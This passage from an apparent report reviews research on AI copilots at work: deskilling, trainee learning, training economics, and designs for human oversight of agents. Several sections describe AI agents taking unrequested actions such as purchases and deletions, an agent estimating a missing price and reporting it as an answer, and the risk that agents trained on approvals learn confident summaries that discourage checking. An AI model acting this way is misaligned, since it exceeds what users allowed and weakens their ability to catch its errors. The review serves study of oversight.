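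Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a better-controlled experiment on a different question. About 270 professionals did a writing task typical of their job. Some wrote alone, some worked on their ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's answer. They all then did a second task without AI.

After the first task, people who had pasted the AI's text felt almost 20% less ownership of the result than people who had written alone. They were also almost 10% less confident that they could do the task without AI, and they found the work almost 10% less meaningful. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas scored about the same as those who had written alone. After the second task, which they wrote themselves, people who had pasted text the first time were still less confident and still found the work less meaningful.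 They were also 21% less satisfied with what they had written.

Because the researchers assigned people to the three groups, the experiment is good evidence that pasting AI text can lower people's confidence. It isn't evidence of lost ability, since the release includes no measure of how well anyone wrote, and half an hour is too short to forget how to write an email. People may have felt less capable, and liked their own text less, because they had just seen a machine produce a polished answer in seconds.

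The experiment lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, and the drop in confidence might have disappeared by the next morning, so Penn State's press release goes too far in saying the effects "cannot be easily undone" by returning to work without AI. But if the drop came back every day, workers who no longer trusted their own writing might hand more of it to AI, get less practice, and eventually lose some of the ability they had wrongly thought was gone.

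### The missing test of office copilots

No published study seems to have measured workers' unaided writing, spreadsheet or analysis skills before and after months of using an office copilot. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether copilots have made experienced office workers worse at their jobs.

Such a study would be feasible. The six-month randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot would have provided much of the missing evidence if even a few hundred of the workers had taken an hour-long test without Copilot at the start and end.

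Researchers who build AI systems have paid little attention to deskilling. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on the subject, although those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and the studies above come from other fields, namely medicine, information systems and research on how people use computers. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the neglect partly to the difficulty of identifying such harms early. This was true at the accounting firm, where nobody noticed a problem until the software was gone.

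Without a direct test, the size of any loss is guesswork. As a rough illustration, suppose office reviewers' detection rate fell by the same proportion as the Polish doctors' rate. A reviewer who used to catch 80% of errors would then catch about 63%. If the copilot's error rate fell from 4% to 2% over the same period, 0.74% of items would contain an uncaught error, slightly fewer than the original 0.8%. Even a loss that large would only roughly cancel out the benefit of the better copilot. (There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in an office.)

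### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention handwriting, which typing has replaced for many purposes, and changing gears by hand in a car. Practising a skill that nobody needs takes time away from learning something more useful. A worker who forgets which Excel menu contains a command, because the copilot always finds it, has lost very little.

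Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about colonoscopy in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They describe "skill reallocation", in which a doctor whose AI reliably marks polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They compare this with calculators and autopilot. They consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading them.

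This objection to treating every lost skill as damage is fair, but the Polish study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything else in exchange. It found no significant change in the number per examination of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. That is mildly reassuring, though advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

The comparison with calculators also has limits. A calculator gives the right answer to whatever someone types, so people can safely forget how to do long multiplication, but they still need to know roughly what answer to expect. Someone who types 12,000 cartons instead of 1,200 at €4.60 gets €55,200, and will notice the mistake only if they know what the firm usually spends. A copilot can also choose the wrong price, month or file by itself, so workers need this knowledge more often with a copilot than with a calculator.

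In the carton budget, the bookkeeper could probably forget how to write the formula for the yearly total without harming the firm. Forgetting that the total should reflect two different prices would be more serious, because the bookkeeper needs to know this to catch the €720 error. But the two skills may be hard to separate if people remember how budgets work largely because they keep building them.

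A harmless loss of skill can also become harmful. Staff at the accounting firm lost skills for years without visible harm because the software did the work correctly. The loss caused problems when managers withdrew the software without checking whether the staff could still do the job.

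## Whether newcomers still learn the work

A newcomer whose first office job comes with a copilot has little skill to lose, like the two accountants who joined their firm as its software arrived. That newcomer may never learn to catch the €720 error in the carton budget.

Juniors have usually learned to judge office work by doing the dull parts of it. Someone who matches invoices to payments every month gets to know what a normal month looks like, and someone who summarises meetings finds out which points the manager thought were missing. A trainee who types €4.60 over the old carton price gets the budget back with a question about January, and probably looks for start dates after that. If a copilot makes the edit, the manager may still catch the error, but it wasn't the trainee's mistake and the trainee learns less from it. (Some junior work teaches nothing. If copilots only fixed margins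 and renamed files, newcomers would have more time for useful practice.)

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains from AI come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed and therefore know what to ask for and what a good answer looks like. If that is right, experienced workers' success with copilots is a poor guide to how the next generation will do.

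Beginners have no earlier skill level to decline from, so researchers have to compare people who learned something with AI to people who learned it without it, and then test both groups without AI. The experiments closest to this design have produced conflicting results.

### Programmers who learned a new library

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

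The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and wasn't significantly faster. (The paper gives this difference as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total.) The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think much of the gap arose because AI users ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer without AI had to resolve three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one.

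The participants were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience who has to learn a new tax rule may therefore face the same problem as a trainee.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

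| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
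| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These 24 people averaged about 51%, which implies that programmers without AI scored roughly 66%. People who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people without AI. Those who had the assistant write everything finished three or four minutes sooner than the group without AI but scored about 27 points lower. For anyone who will need the library again, the time saved is not worth the lost learning.

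The groups are tiny, though, and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant. The curious ones may have asked more questions and might have done well anyway, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have helped the others. Thinking does seem to matter more than activity alone, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it.

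The experiment took about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. Someone who needed Trio for next week's work might have read the code more carefully. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks to harm learning more than a chat assistant, because the user doesn't even have to write questions. That is plausible for a copilot that edits a workbook while the trainee watches, but they didn't test it.

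There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer learners practise in a different style from earlier ones, and that the difference is consistent with AI use. It says its data don't show that AI caused the difference, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for the causal part of its argument.

### Freelancers who correct AI drafts

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes how beginners could lose practice even if they never choose to use AI. Freelancers report that clients now generate routine text themselves and hire a freelancer to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. A content writer then spends hours correcting AI errors, time that would once have gone into learning to write. This affects freelancers more than employees because freelancers train mainly through paid jobs.

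Translation went through the same change earlier. As machine translation improved, much of the market moved from translating texts to correcting machine drafts at lower rates. Rajpal points out that correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch. As AI improves, clients may automate the corrections too, leaving people who have spent years making them without the old skill or a new one.

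This position paper draws on interviews that were still under way. It does not give the number of participants or measure anyone's skill. The drop in pay and the change in tasks are believable, but the deskilling is a prediction. Correcting drafts can also teach workers something, particularly if they have to find out why a passage is wrong. Rajpal leaves open whether clients could design the work that way. A trainee in an office will usually at least have colleagues to ask.

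### Support agents during outages

The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster, with a small drop in quality. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, puts the gain for novices at 34%.

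ZNetwork's *The Other Thing Work Produces* reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of these gains during outages, which suggests that the gains did not come entirely from the software. Outages are a useful test because nobody chooses when they happen and the agents are doing their normal job rather than taking a quiz.

The agents would also have improved with ordinary experience, so the comparison has to separate that improvement from what they learned from the AI. The staged introduction helps because some agents were still working without the assistant while others had it. The agents kept only part of their improvement when they lost the software. An agent can also get quicker by picking up good phrases and standard solutions without getting better at noticing when the assistant is wrong.

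This job seems well suited to learning from AI because, many times a day, the agent sees a suggestion, decides whether to use it, and soon finds out whether the customer's problem has gone away. In contrast, a trainee who approves a budget in January may not hear about a mistake until the summer.

### Cover letters

In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues found that people can learn more with AI while working less. In their first experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

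People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone, but their later letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. Among the 87% of participants who came back the next day for another test without AI, the advantage was 0.41. Independent readers who compared pairs of letters saw a smaller difference, preferring letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from those who had practised alone 50% of the time.

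The participants who practised alone were easy to outperform, because by the next day they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all. They had spent about four minutes on a single letter. A second experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with stronger alternatives. Everyone wrote a practice letter alone and improved it the following day with the AI tool, with Google, or with a rewrite and comments from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. In the final test without help, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations above the Google group and 0.20 above the editor group. Readers chose letters from the AI and editor groups equally often.

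The score favours the AI somewhat. GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so an editor who improved a letter in some other way got little credit for it. Human markers agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, and Claude's marks gave similar results, but that shows only that the marking was consistent. The equal split among readers is probably the fairer verdict. It is still a remarkable one, because the AI's help arrived in seconds and costs almost nothing. (One of the five researchers works at Microsoft Research.)

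In a third experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants were shown a letter that AI had rewritten but couldn't edit it. They did as well afterwards as people who had practised with the tool, and 0.37 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone. People apparently learned from the good example. An office could get the same benefit from a folder of well-written letters, although a copilot can produce an example for the specific letter a trainee is struggling with.

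### Better work without learning

AI can also help people do a task without teaching them anything. Wiles and colleagues had consultants without technical training do data science tasks with AI. According to Shen and Tamkin, Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, because the consultants' improved abilities didn't last once they lost access to it. Shen and Tamkin also cite research by Wu and colleagues on office writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails. People wrote better texts with AI but did no better on later tasks they did alone.

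A consultant who needs one statistical analysis a year, and would otherwise have asked a colleague for it, loses nothing by not learning how to do it. This differs from the harm in the Trio experiment, where AI users ended up knowing less than people who had done the same tasks without AI. The consultant's lack of skill becomes a problem if the firm sees good analyses, concludes that the consultant can now do them, and puts the consultant in charge of checking them.

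### Why the results differ

Whether learners try a task before using AI seems to affect how much they learn, but it can't be the whole explanation. The cover-letter participants all edited a bad letter alone before the lesson, and Lira and colleagues mention other evidence that people learn more when they try first than when they use AI first. The Trio programmers could ask for the solution immediately, and those who did usually learned little. But the two who scored 86% also began with code from the AI and asked about it afterwards.

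How much newcomers learn also depends on what the copilot produces. A finished letter can be sent and also serve as an example for the next one, because what makes it good is visible on the page: short sentences, a clear layout, one request. A finished budget shows much less. A trainee can't tell from the correct total of €65,520 that it combines two prices. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where the answer often doesn't show how it was reached. On this view, newcomers should learn more about drafting from copilots than about spreadsheets, though Wu and colleagues' result suggests that they may not learn even drafting.

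The tests also measured different things. Lira and colleagues asked people to write another letter of the same kind. Shen and Tamkin asked about concepts and faults, and deliberately left out writing code. The Trio programmers who relied on AI might have been able to write a similar program from memory, and the cover-letter writers might not have been able to explain what was wrong with somebody else's letter, but neither experiment tested this. Finding faults is the more relevant test for someone who will review a copilot's work, so the Trio result deserves more weight than its 52 participants would suggest.

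Managers are unlikely to know which trainees understand the work unless they test them. A trainee with a copilot may hand in clean reconciliations from the first week, whether or not they understand them. Trainees' own impressions don't help much either. People who practised writing cover letters with AI learned more than people who practised alone, but they didn't believe they had.

No study seems to have followed new office workers for months, some with a copilot and some without, and then tested them all without one. For now, it seems likely that beginners who let a copilot do the whole job learn less about that job, while those who use one for examples and explanations learn almost as much as they would without it, and sometimes more.

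### Who pays for training

Even if copilots can teach, firms may have less reason to take on people who need to learn. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills because a rival can then hire the trained worker. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that professional firms got around this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400–600 an hour. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income but still has to pay for training.

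Suppose an accounting firm pays a trainee €30,000 a year and spends €10,000 worth of senior staff's time on teaching. The trainee's routine work is worth €38,000, so the year costs the firm €2,000. If a copilot does half of that work instead, the cost rises to €21,000. Once trained, the worker brings in €8,000 a year more than they are paid, so the firm would need more than two and a half years to recover its costs, up from three months. Throughout that time, a rival that has trained nobody can offer the worker up to €8,000 a year more.

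Garicano and Luis Rayo, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, turned this into a formal model in *Training in the Age of AI*. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, it assumes that trainees have no money to pay for their training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they pay with work. AI then has two opposite effects. It makes basic work worthless as payment, which raises the level at which a trainee becomes useful. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and more to offer near the end of their training. What matters is the ratio

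R = output of a fully trained worker ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If R is greater than e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if a novice at that level does €40,000 worth of bookkeeping a year and a trained bookkeeper with a copilot does €120,000, R is 3, which is above the threshold. If better AI later raises these figures to €60,000 and €150,000, both produce more but R falls to 2.5. Training can still continue at that point, but it gets shorter because seniors have less left to teach that AI can't do. Further advances in AI could make it unprofitable altogether.

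The model gives a reason why a better copilot might be bad for trainees, but R is hard to measure for a real job. The model also leaves out some of firms' reasons to train, such as building knowledge of their own clients that no outside hire would have. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, cited by McKinsey, nearly three times as many respondents expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. But a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn, so trainees may keep their jobs but lose part of their training.

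### Which experts newcomers learn from

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows how training could suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In this model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. A project involves N units of routine work, machines can do I of them, and a novice can do one, so every expert who runs a project takes on N − I novices. In the long run, output grows by a rate g per generation, where

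1 + g = (N − I)^θ

The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are less rare.

Take 100 novices and 100 experts. If each project needs four novices, the best 25 experts train everybody. If machines take over one more unit of work, each project needs only three novices, and the best 33 experts or so share them out. All 100 novices still have jobs, and output rises at once because machines do the routine work better and more experts can run projects. But about 25 novices now learn from people who previously weren't good enough to train anyone, and later they pass on what they learned. With θ at 0.5, growth per generation falls from 100% to about 73%. (Only the direction of the change means anything here.)

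Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against their knowledge and can't accept a wage below zero. The top experts therefore have no reason to consider what the lost places with them would have been worth.

The result reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects and train more novices in total. New kinds of work that need people also raise growth in the model. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior employment fits displacement better. But that evidence doesn't show whom the affected juniors learn from instead, and the spread of working from home may explain some of the decline in junior employment.

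The assumption that novices learn by working beside an expert has some support. Ide cites a study of a large company in which younger engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. But in the basic model, AI does not teach novices. Garicano argues that the support agents' AI assistant helped novices by spreading the best agents' methods. If copilots can do that for bookkeeping or contract review, it will matter less which expert a newcomer works for.

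## What helps workers check output and keep their skills

A measure meant to help workers can change how many errors they catch, how long they take, how confident they are, or how well they later work without AI. Most studies cover only one or two of these outcomes, and confidence seems to be the easiest to raise. If a firm redesigned its copilot so that workers could follow its steps more easily and felt surer of the result, they might still miss the €720 error in the carton budget.

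### An Excel agent that pauses

Sabouri and colleagues built an Excel agent called PISTA because they think people should take part in an agent's work instead of inspecting it afterwards. Before it starts, PISTA lists its planned actions and the decisions the user may care about, and the user can edit the list. For the carton budget, the list might include "apply the new price to all months", which the worker could correct before any figure changed.

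PISTA then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, a side panel shows what PISTA did and why, along with the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The worker can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them as a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison. It also suggests questions and edits for people who don't know what to look for.

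Several of these features came from a preliminary study in which eight people tried a simpler version on a warehouse restocking task. All liked being able to correct one step at a time, but five hesitated to do it because they couldn't predict what else would change. Very small steps also disrupted their work, so PISTA groups minor operations together.

In the main experiment, 16 people, 12 of them graduate students, used both PISTA and a version of the agent without these features, which made all its changes at once and summarised them. Participants met 53% of the tasks' requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. They detected 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, a difference of about six problems across the 16 sessions. The researchers don't report a significant difference on either measure. The count of detected problems includes those that PISTA pointed out. Because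 the agent worked live, it may also have made more mistakes in some sessions than in others.

PISTA did more to help people understand the agent's work. When participants explained what the agent had done and why, they made 4.4 relevant points on average after using PISTA and 2.9 after the ordinary agent, though PISTA had just shown them explanations they could repeat. Their instructions to PISTA were less than half as long, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But only six used the formula display, the feature most likely to expose a mistake like the one in January's cost. One participant trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking.

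Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part while the agent works. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that people understand an agent's work better when they follow it step by step. It doesn't show that these people let fewer errors through, or how much time the pauses add.

### A clearer record of finished work

Workers often come back to a job that an agent finished while they were doing something else. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how to help people check such work, through three studies with 12 technology employees each. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and keeps a long record of its steps and screenshots.

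In one task in the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

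For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged 48 answers with this display and 48 with the ordinary record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it. The published averages also make it possible to work out how many errors people caught:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
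|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers flagged as wrong | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false flags. People who caught errors did so about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. With the new display, participants were more confident after missing an error (4.8) than after catching one (4.2).

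The display may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick, which looked like an independent check. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made results with the two displays more similar than they would be in everyday use.

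The two papers reach different conclusions from fairly similar results. Both designs raised people's trust or confidence, but neither clearly improved the outcome closest to catching errors. PISTA's best results concern understanding, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't measure in the same way.

There are also reasons why pausing might work better. With PISTA, a worker can correct a decision before later steps depend on it, and can judge a formula without relying on the agent's account. A panel showing that one price cell feeds all twelve months could expose the €720 error, which a green tick beside "price updated" would hide. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two designs using the same workbook with the same planted errors.

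### Questions that make people think first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think a little before they can accept an AI's answer. People may have to write down their own answer first, or they may get to decide whether to see the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs reduce overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice do. But people found the most effective designs frustrating and preferred easier systems, even though they performed worse with them.

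*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of these functions with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and a control group answered none. In the carton case, a question about assumptions might be "When does the plan assume the new price starts?"

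The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a vendor that relied on user ratings would probably have chosen the less effective design. The study is one of the few tests of such prompts on something like office writing, but it doesn't show whether they would help with spreadsheets or still work after workers had seen them many times.

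How well people check also depends on which choice takes more effort. People flagged fewer emissions figures when they had to type corrections, so a copilot that requires workers to explain why they rejected a draft but lets them accept it with one click could make checking worse. For a prepared reply to the supplier, a better design might show the question "Do you want to accept the new price?" before the text. Nobody seems to have tested this with prepared office drafts.

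### Approval requests and approval fatigue

An agent can also ask for permission before it acts. If it asks too often, people may stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it. These figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because the sample leaves out sessions that nobody reported.

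*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the best test on everyday office-like tasks. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, purchases and deletions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action individually, some relied on an AI model to review the actions, and some set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

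People who decided case by case blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the AI reviewer blocked about 54%, and standing rules blocked about 40%. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but they didn't reliably save time once setup time was counted.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they usually still had to decide for themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules. Approval fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the people who saw fewer requests approved more bad actions, and reviewing 18 actions is unlikely to exhaust anyone. Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why standing rules did worst. It does suggest that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to make people more careful.

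A firm shouldn't treat frequent approval as proof of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A standing agent that learned from such clicks could wrongly conclude that its user always accepts new prices.

### Does agent design push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers build agents makes human oversight fail. Agents produce more text and actions than a person can follow, then ask the person to approve them. People start approving out of habit and, as in Bainbridge's argument, lose the skills that oversight requires. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking.

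The first part of this argument is convincing and fits the shortcuts developers described in interviews. The claim about lost skills has much weaker support, especially for office workers. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened in an office copilot.

One objection is that more human involvement would tire workers and cancel the time saved. Suppose an agent saves 25 minutes on a job. If it stops ten times and each proper check takes two minutes, it saves only five minutes. If it stops three times, it saves 19. Workers who want to keep the full 25 minutes will approve the requests without checking properly, so the agent will still be interrupted and the firm won't get the checks it wanted.

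Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They propose limits on what an agent may do alone, approval for consequential actions rather than every action, and review of related changes in one batch. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions should need approval. At the catering firm, an agent should probably ask before accepting a price but not before fixing a column width.

Approving a whole plan also reduces interruptions, but Sabouri and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that the most frequent approval requests tend to contain the least information, often just a raw command on one line. A useful request about the carton budget would show the old and new costs for January, because a worker can't judge "Allow edit to B4?"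 without opening the file.

### Planted errors, second reviewers and automatic checks

A firm could put known errors into a copilot's output and see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this, as do Armstrong and Shah (2026) in *Humans in the Loop*, a study by Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers of how companies use generative AI. The firm could then measure what share of these errors its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from usage statistics or workers' confidence. Adding errors would also make them more common, which might help reviewers catch a larger share of them.

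An estimate of any one worker's detection rate would be rough. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Pooling results across a department would give a more precise estimate and feel less like surveillance. The firm would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the document, and vary the errors so that reviewers didn't just learn to recognize the planted ones.

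Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people review office documents, including in the BCG experiment with human resources and finance managers. Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors also make office workers more careful. They might, since the programmers who reviewed an agent's code caught more silent defects after learning how they had done.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a second reviewer for consequential actions, but again they don't test this on office work. Two reviewers will probably tend to miss the same errors, which makes the second less useful. If each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. But if half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. A second reviewer with different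 knowledge, such as a bookkeeper who checks a salesperson's budget, should help more than another salesperson. Both reviewers may also check less if each counts on the other.

Automatic checks suit properties that can be checked without judgement. A simple program could list every value that changed in a workbook, including indirect changes. It would show the rise in January's carton cost, though someone would still have to recognise it as wrong. An AI reviewer can cover less clear-cut cases. In Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer did somewhat worse than people who decided case by case, but it was judging whether to permit actions, not whether figures in a file were right. A reviewer built on the same model as the copilot might also misread an email the same way the copilot did.

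### Practice, first attempts and training

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that workers regularly do their main tasks without AI, or alternate between doing them with and without it. No one seems to have tested whether this preserves office skills or how much practice is enough. It is a sensible precaution mainly because it can take little time. If a copilot saves a bookkeeper 25 minutes on a monthly budget update, doing one update a year by hand gives up about 8% of the time saved. The firm would also see how well the bookkeeper works unaided and could compare the result with the previous year's.

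One budget a year may be far too little to maintain the skill, but it would still reveal a problem before the firm needed the skill urgently. The accountants in Northern Europe had no such warning when their firm dropped its software.

Trying a task before seeing the AI's answer could help workers check that answer. A worker who has calculated a total of €65,520 will notice that the copilot's €66,240 is different, but a rough guess of "about 65,000" might not be enough to reveal the error. Trying first could also help workers learn, though this is less clear. Doing every task twice would make the copilot pointless, so first attempts make most sense for trainees and for unfamiliar work.

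Firms that want to train workers to check AI output have little evidence on what to teach. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Copilot. The experiment tested two ways to improve how people work with AI, but neither was specifically about finding errors.

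First, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan in a Teams call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs required to use Copilot this way scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who chose their own method. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 produced a document with the required method and 93 did with their own.

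These numbers may make the required method look worse than it is. Many pairs couldn't connect for the call, and everyone required to use the method took part in the afternoon, while the others did so in the morning. An AI model graded the documents and favoured longer ones, which accounts for about a third of the difference in scores. Even so, the pairs who did use Copilot together scored lower than the free-choice group. A firm that wants to impose a checking procedure should try it on real work first, because the procedure can hinder the work.

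The employees then worked alone. Some had standard Copilot training, and others learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" or "smart intern". The first group averaged 17.3 out of 20 and the second 18.1, a difference that could be due to chance. More of the second group got a perfect score (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents had received the maximum score, and more than half of the second group handed in nothing.

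The experiment measured neither error detection nor later work without AI, so it can't show whether the training made anyone a better reviewer. Thinking of Copilot as an intern might remind people to check its work. It might also lead them to check less, as the "AI team member" label seemed to do with some managers in the BCG experiment.

Teaching workers more about their subject may help more than general training in AI. Programmers' skill in Python predicted how many silent defects they caught, but their experience with AI agents didn't. This doesn't prove that a Python course would have helped, but it is a reason to teach budget reviewers about accounting before prompts.

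### What companies do

Armstrong and Shah studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, they interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. The companies were mostly large and established. They began discussing agents only near the end of that period, so the study describes an earlier stage than Autopilot.

One insurance company gave thousands of employees access to an internal AI tool after a 10-minute tutorial on using it securely. Managers at the companies studied often judged early projects by how many people used them, and later by time saved. The researchers found no company that had a way to measure the value of general-purpose AI tools when employees chose their own uses. They also found no consensus on training and no consistent evidence on how the tools changed the skills jobs required.

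Some companies built useful limits into particular jobs. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, AI helped assemble documents for drug approvals, but the person in charge still had to be an expert who knew what a good document looked like. The researchers doubt a novice could do that job with AI alone, because the novice couldn't tell whether the output was reliable.

Armstrong and Shah recommend that employers support learning, preserve teamwork, keep investing in expertise, and reward workers for vigilance. They base this advice on interviews and older research into automation. They didn't compare companies that followed the advice with companies that didn't, so it has weaker support than an experiment would provide.

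Another company reduced the amount of AI output that anyone had to check. It used a language model to summarise and sort customers' questions, but ordinary software sent a fixed answer to each kind of question, because the company couldn't predict exactly what the model would write. The model could still put a question in the wrong category, but it couldn't send a customer a made-up discount. The catering firm could handle price increases similarly by letting its copilot choose only from a few approved replies, including one that tells the supplier the firm will check the agreement first.
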